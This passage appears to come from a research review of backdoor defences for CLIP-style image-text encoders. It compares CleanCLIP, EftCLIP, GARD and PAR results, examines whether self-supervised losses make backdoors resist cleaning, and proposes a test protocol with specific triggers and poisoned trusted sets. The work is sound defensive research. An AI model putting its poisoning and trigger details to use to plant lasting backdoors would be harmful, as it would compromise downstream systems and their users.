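New defences usually appear to perform better than CleanCLIP, but CleanCLIP's results vary greatly between papers. Four groups have reported its results against the BadCLIP attack on OpenAI's ResNet-50. Before CleanCLIP was applied, the poisoned models all had 58–59% accuracy and an attack success rate of about 99%.

| Source of the CleanCLIP result | Accuracy after cleaning | ASR after cleaning |
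|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 57.71 | 94.44 |
| The BadCLIP paper | 54.0 | 89.6 |
| *Perturb and Recover* | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.38 | 19.97 |

The versions of CleanCLIP that left the model with lower accuracy also left it with a lower ASR. Kong and colleagues' version removed very little of the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy by only about a point, so it probably changed the weights less than the others did. Wang and colleagues' result may also have been affected by their target, which was "mushroom" where the other groups used "banana". A new defence can therefore seem much better than CleanCLIP or only slightly better, depending on how aggressively its inventors fine-tuned with CleanCLIP.

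The EftCLIP paper appears to compare results for different target labels. For OpenAI's model, Hossain and colleagues report the same poisoned and CleanCLIP figures as Bansal and colleagues, whom they cite for both models. But Bansal and colleagues used the target label "banana", while Hossain and colleagues used "umbrella". Results in *Perturb and Recover* varied by 35 points between target words, so the improvement from 17% to 13.87% is weak evidence that EftCLIP cleans better.

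EftCLIP's detection step also needs more than clean data. Hossain and colleagues tested it by adding the trigger to 500 or 1,000 images, and it flagged 87.4% to 90.1% of them. Someone who downloads a suspicious model and has only trusted images would have no triggered images for it to detect.

Some of GARD's good accuracy comes from training on the benchmark's own classes. Its trusted set is 20,000 labelled images from ImageNet, and zero-shot accuracy is measured on ImageNet too. Fine-tuning one poisoned model on these images with only the image-text loss raised its accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66%, while its backdoor kept an ASR of 99.90%. Kong and colleagues also train on ImageNet images, with 16 per class.

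When Wang and colleagues gave the other methods the same 20,000 images, plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR left ASRs above 77% on four of the six attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods depend on larger collections of clean data. But if the runs still lasted 10 epochs with batches of 64, the number of training steps also fell, from about 78,000 to about 3,100. Training longer on the small set would show whether the methods needed more images or just more steps.

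### Self-supervision in released encoders

SLIP, by Mu and colleagues, is the released model most similar to those that Verma and colleagues tested. From the start of pretraining, it uses a loss that pulls the embeddings of two altered copies of each image together and pushes them away from those of other images, but it has no such loss for texts.

*Supervision Exists Everywhere* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeCLIP slightly earlier in the same year. DeCLIP also matches two altered copies of an image, but doesn't push different images apart. It trains the model to predict hidden words in captions, compares altered images with altered captions, and uses similar captions from elsewhere in the dataset as extra matches. The paper reports a zero-shot accuracy of 60.4% for a ResNet-50, 0.8 points above OpenAI's, with about a seventh of the data.

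Later encoders replaced the contrastive image loss with self-distillation and masked prediction. *TIPS* (Maninis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines both with an image-text contrastive loss. In self-distillation, a "student" network receives a small crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a larger view. In simplified form, the loss for one image and the update of the teacher are

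$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad \theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

Here $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the $k$-th entries of the teacher's and the student's outputs after a softmax, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. Because $m$ is slightly below 1, the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. In masked prediction, the student receives an image with some squares hidden and learns to reproduce the teacher's features for those squares.

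SigLIP 2, by Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google (2025), adds the same two losses to a sigmoid image-text loss and a captioning loss. It uses them only after 80% of training and applies them to additional altered copies of the picture, so the image-text loss still receives the original. The CleanCLIP loss is arranged the same way, so a patched picture stays matched with its false caption.

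| Model | Self-supervised loss on images | Self-supervised loss on texts | When it is active | Similarity to the SSL that Verma and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | Contrastive | None | From the start | High for images |
| DeCLIP | Matching altered copies | Predicting hidden words | From the start | Fairly high for images, low for texts |
| TIPS | Self-distillation and masked prediction | None | From the start | Partial |
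| SigLIP 2 | Self-distillation and masked prediction | None | Last 20% of training | Partial, and only late in training |

Whether these differences matter depends on why mixed-objective encoders resist cleaning. If they resist because SSL makes the response to the trigger robust, the main difference to check is whether a loss rewards the encoder for recognising the patch in two views of the same image. Self-distillation can reward this whenever the student's crop contains the patch. Saha and colleagues found strong backdoors in BYOL, which also trains a student to match a slowly changing teacher.

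Masked prediction gives less reason for concern. The student can't infer a hidden patch from the rest of the picture if the patch was placed at random, and when the patch is visible, the loss mostly covers other squares. In Saha and colleagues' comparison, the backdoor was far weaker in MAE, the masked method, than in BYOL, though this may be partly because they fine-tuned the whole MAE model.

SigLIP 2 adds its self-supervised losses only for the last fifth of training, which could reduce their effect or only delay it. By then, the image-text loss has had most of training to learn any backdoor in the data, but the poisoned pairs would still be there. When Verma and colleagues poisoned a finished CLIP checkpoint, adding SSL at that stage was enough to roughly double the accuracy lost in cleaning. However, their SSL loss was active from the moment the model first trained on the trigger, whereas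 SigLIP 2's would act on a backdoor the model had already learned, so whether their result applies to SigLIP 2 needs to be tested.

Existing defence tests still cover models that people use. *Perturb and Recover* lists LLaVA, VILA and CogVLM as systems built on CLIP's image encoder, and OpenAI's CLIP was trained without a self-supervised loss. Tests are missing for newer encoders, whose developers added self-supervision largely to improve tasks that need spatial detail, such as segmentation and depth estimation.

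### What pretraining with MMCL alone would cost

Verma and colleagues advise developers to pretrain with MMCL alone, so that they can clean the model later if its data turn out to be poisoned. The effect on accuracy varies between studies. SLIP gained 5.2 points of zero-shot accuracy from self-supervision, while three of Bansal and colleagues' four encoders became less accurate with it. Much of what TIPS and SigLIP 2 would lose without self-supervision would also not show up in zero-shot accuracy, which does not measure segmentation or depth estimation.

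SLIP reached 42.8% accuracy with self-supervision and 37.6% without it. We can roughly estimate when the advice would help by assuming that cleaning would reduce these accuracies by the same proportions as in Verma and colleagues' experiments, counting small gains as no change.

| Losses taken from | MMCL alone, after cleaning | With self-supervision, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CC3M (0% and 17%) | 37.6 | 35.5 |
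| ResNet-50 on CC6M (0% and 45%) | 37.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT on CC6M (30% and 41%) | 26.3 | 25.3 |

Even the smaller of the ResNet losses cancels SLIP's gain. The ViT losses leave the two objectives about equal, and SLIP's model was itself a vision transformer. This comparison combines different models and datasets, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that the advice is better supported for the ResNet-50 than for the transformers that newer encoders use.

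The calculation also assumes that the developer will clean the model. A developer who never cleans it loses the benefits of self-supervision and keeps any backdoor in the model. Nobody can measure the ASR of an unknown trigger, so the advice is useful only if developers clean models as a routine precaution.

The advice can help an organisation that pretrains on web data it can't fully review and that has a trusted set for cleaning. Because it controls pretraining, it also has other options, including SafeCLIP. Someone who downloads a finished model can't choose its objective. They can prefer a model whose publisher reports using only an image-text loss, but this doesn't protect them from a dishonest publisher, who can train with other losses and not report them.

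The advice also depends on CleanCLIP being the available defence. Of the newer methods, prompt tuning seems the most likely to work on mixed-objective encoders because it doesn't change the encoder's weights, though it would protect only the classifier that uses the new prompts. PAR and GARD do change the weights, but neither reuses the SSL term from pretraining. If one of them cleaned both kinds of encoder equally well, there would be little security reason to give up self-supervision.

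### A minimum test for a new defence

A basic test should compare a contrastive-only encoder with a mixed-objective one, both pretrained on the same poisoned data with the same batch size. It should use both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, since Verma and colleagues' results differed so much between them. Each of the four combinations also needs an unpoisoned control, cleaned in the same way.

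Three triggers would cover the main differences found so far: a noise patch, a striped patch and a pattern over the whole image. The noise patch allows comparison with earlier work, and the other two test whether the defence works only on noise or only on patches. The striped patch should also have a different target word. Training a separate model for each trigger would require 12 poisoned encoders and 4 clean ones. A group with less computing power could plant all three backdoors in one encoder, each with its own target, which would reduce the pretraining runs from 16 to eight. The backdoors might affect each other, so it would be worth training one single-trigger model as a check.

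Training from scratch on 3 million pairs gives weak classifiers, so the test should also include a strong public encoder trained with self-supervised losses, such as SigLIP 2. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on poisoned data with only the image-text loss and another with the self-supervised losses as well. The first copy would show whether self-supervision during pretraining is enough to make a backdoor added later resist clean fine-tuning.

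Cleaning takes little compute by comparison. Wang and colleagues needed 42.5 minutes for GARD and 215 minutes for CleanCLIP on one consumer graphics card.

The stopping rule should use only what a defender can measure. One option is to set an accuracy budget $b$ in advance and choose the strongest cleaning that stays within it:

$$\eta^* = \max\{\eta : A(\eta) \ge (1-b)\,A_{\text{before}}\}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(\eta)$ is the accuracy of the last model from that run. The researchers would measure ASR only after choosing $\eta^*$. The CleanCLIP runs on the striped patch in *Perturb and Recover* show how this would work. The poisoned model had an accuracy of 57.6%, and learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003 reduced it to 55.5%, 53.0% and 49.8%. A budget of 10% sets the minimum at 51.8%, which selects the middle rate and gives an ASR of 62.3%. A budget of 15% selects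 the highest rate and gives 16.8%. Since the budget matters so much, papers should report results for several budgets and tune every baseline by the same rule.

This rule works less well when accuracy fluctuates during cleaning, as it did in the mixed-objective encoders. The alternative is for researchers to tune the defence on a backdoor they planted themselves, fix every setting and then test it on other backdoors. *Perturb and Recover* comes close to this, as it chose PAR's settings using the striped patch on the ResNet-50 and kept them for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. But settings tuned on a contrastive-only encoder may be wrong for a mixed-objective one, so the model used for tuning should have the same pretraining objective as the model to be cleaned.

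The test should also measure the backdoor on more than one task. After PAR was applied to a ViT-B/32 backdoored with the triangle trigger, the ASR in ImageNet classification was 15.9%. In a caption-search task, the target still appeared among the five best captions for 91.5% of triggered images. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier for the target to be among the top five captions than to be the top label, but a model that fails this often in search is hardly clean. Training a new linear classifier on the image encoder would be another check.

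One version of the test should include a little poison in the trusted data. Adding one poisoned image to GARD's 20,000 raised the ASR of BadCLIP from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding five raised it to 83.08%. PAR resisted the poison better, with an ASR of 10.7% for blended stripes when 50 of its 250,000 images were poisoned. That is the same proportion as four images in GARD's set, although the triggers and encoders differed. Synthetic pairs might avoid the problem, because the defender can generate them instead of collecting them from the web. With 250,000 synthetic pairs, PAR reduced the striped patch's ASR on ViT-B/32 to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% with real pairs, but accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%.
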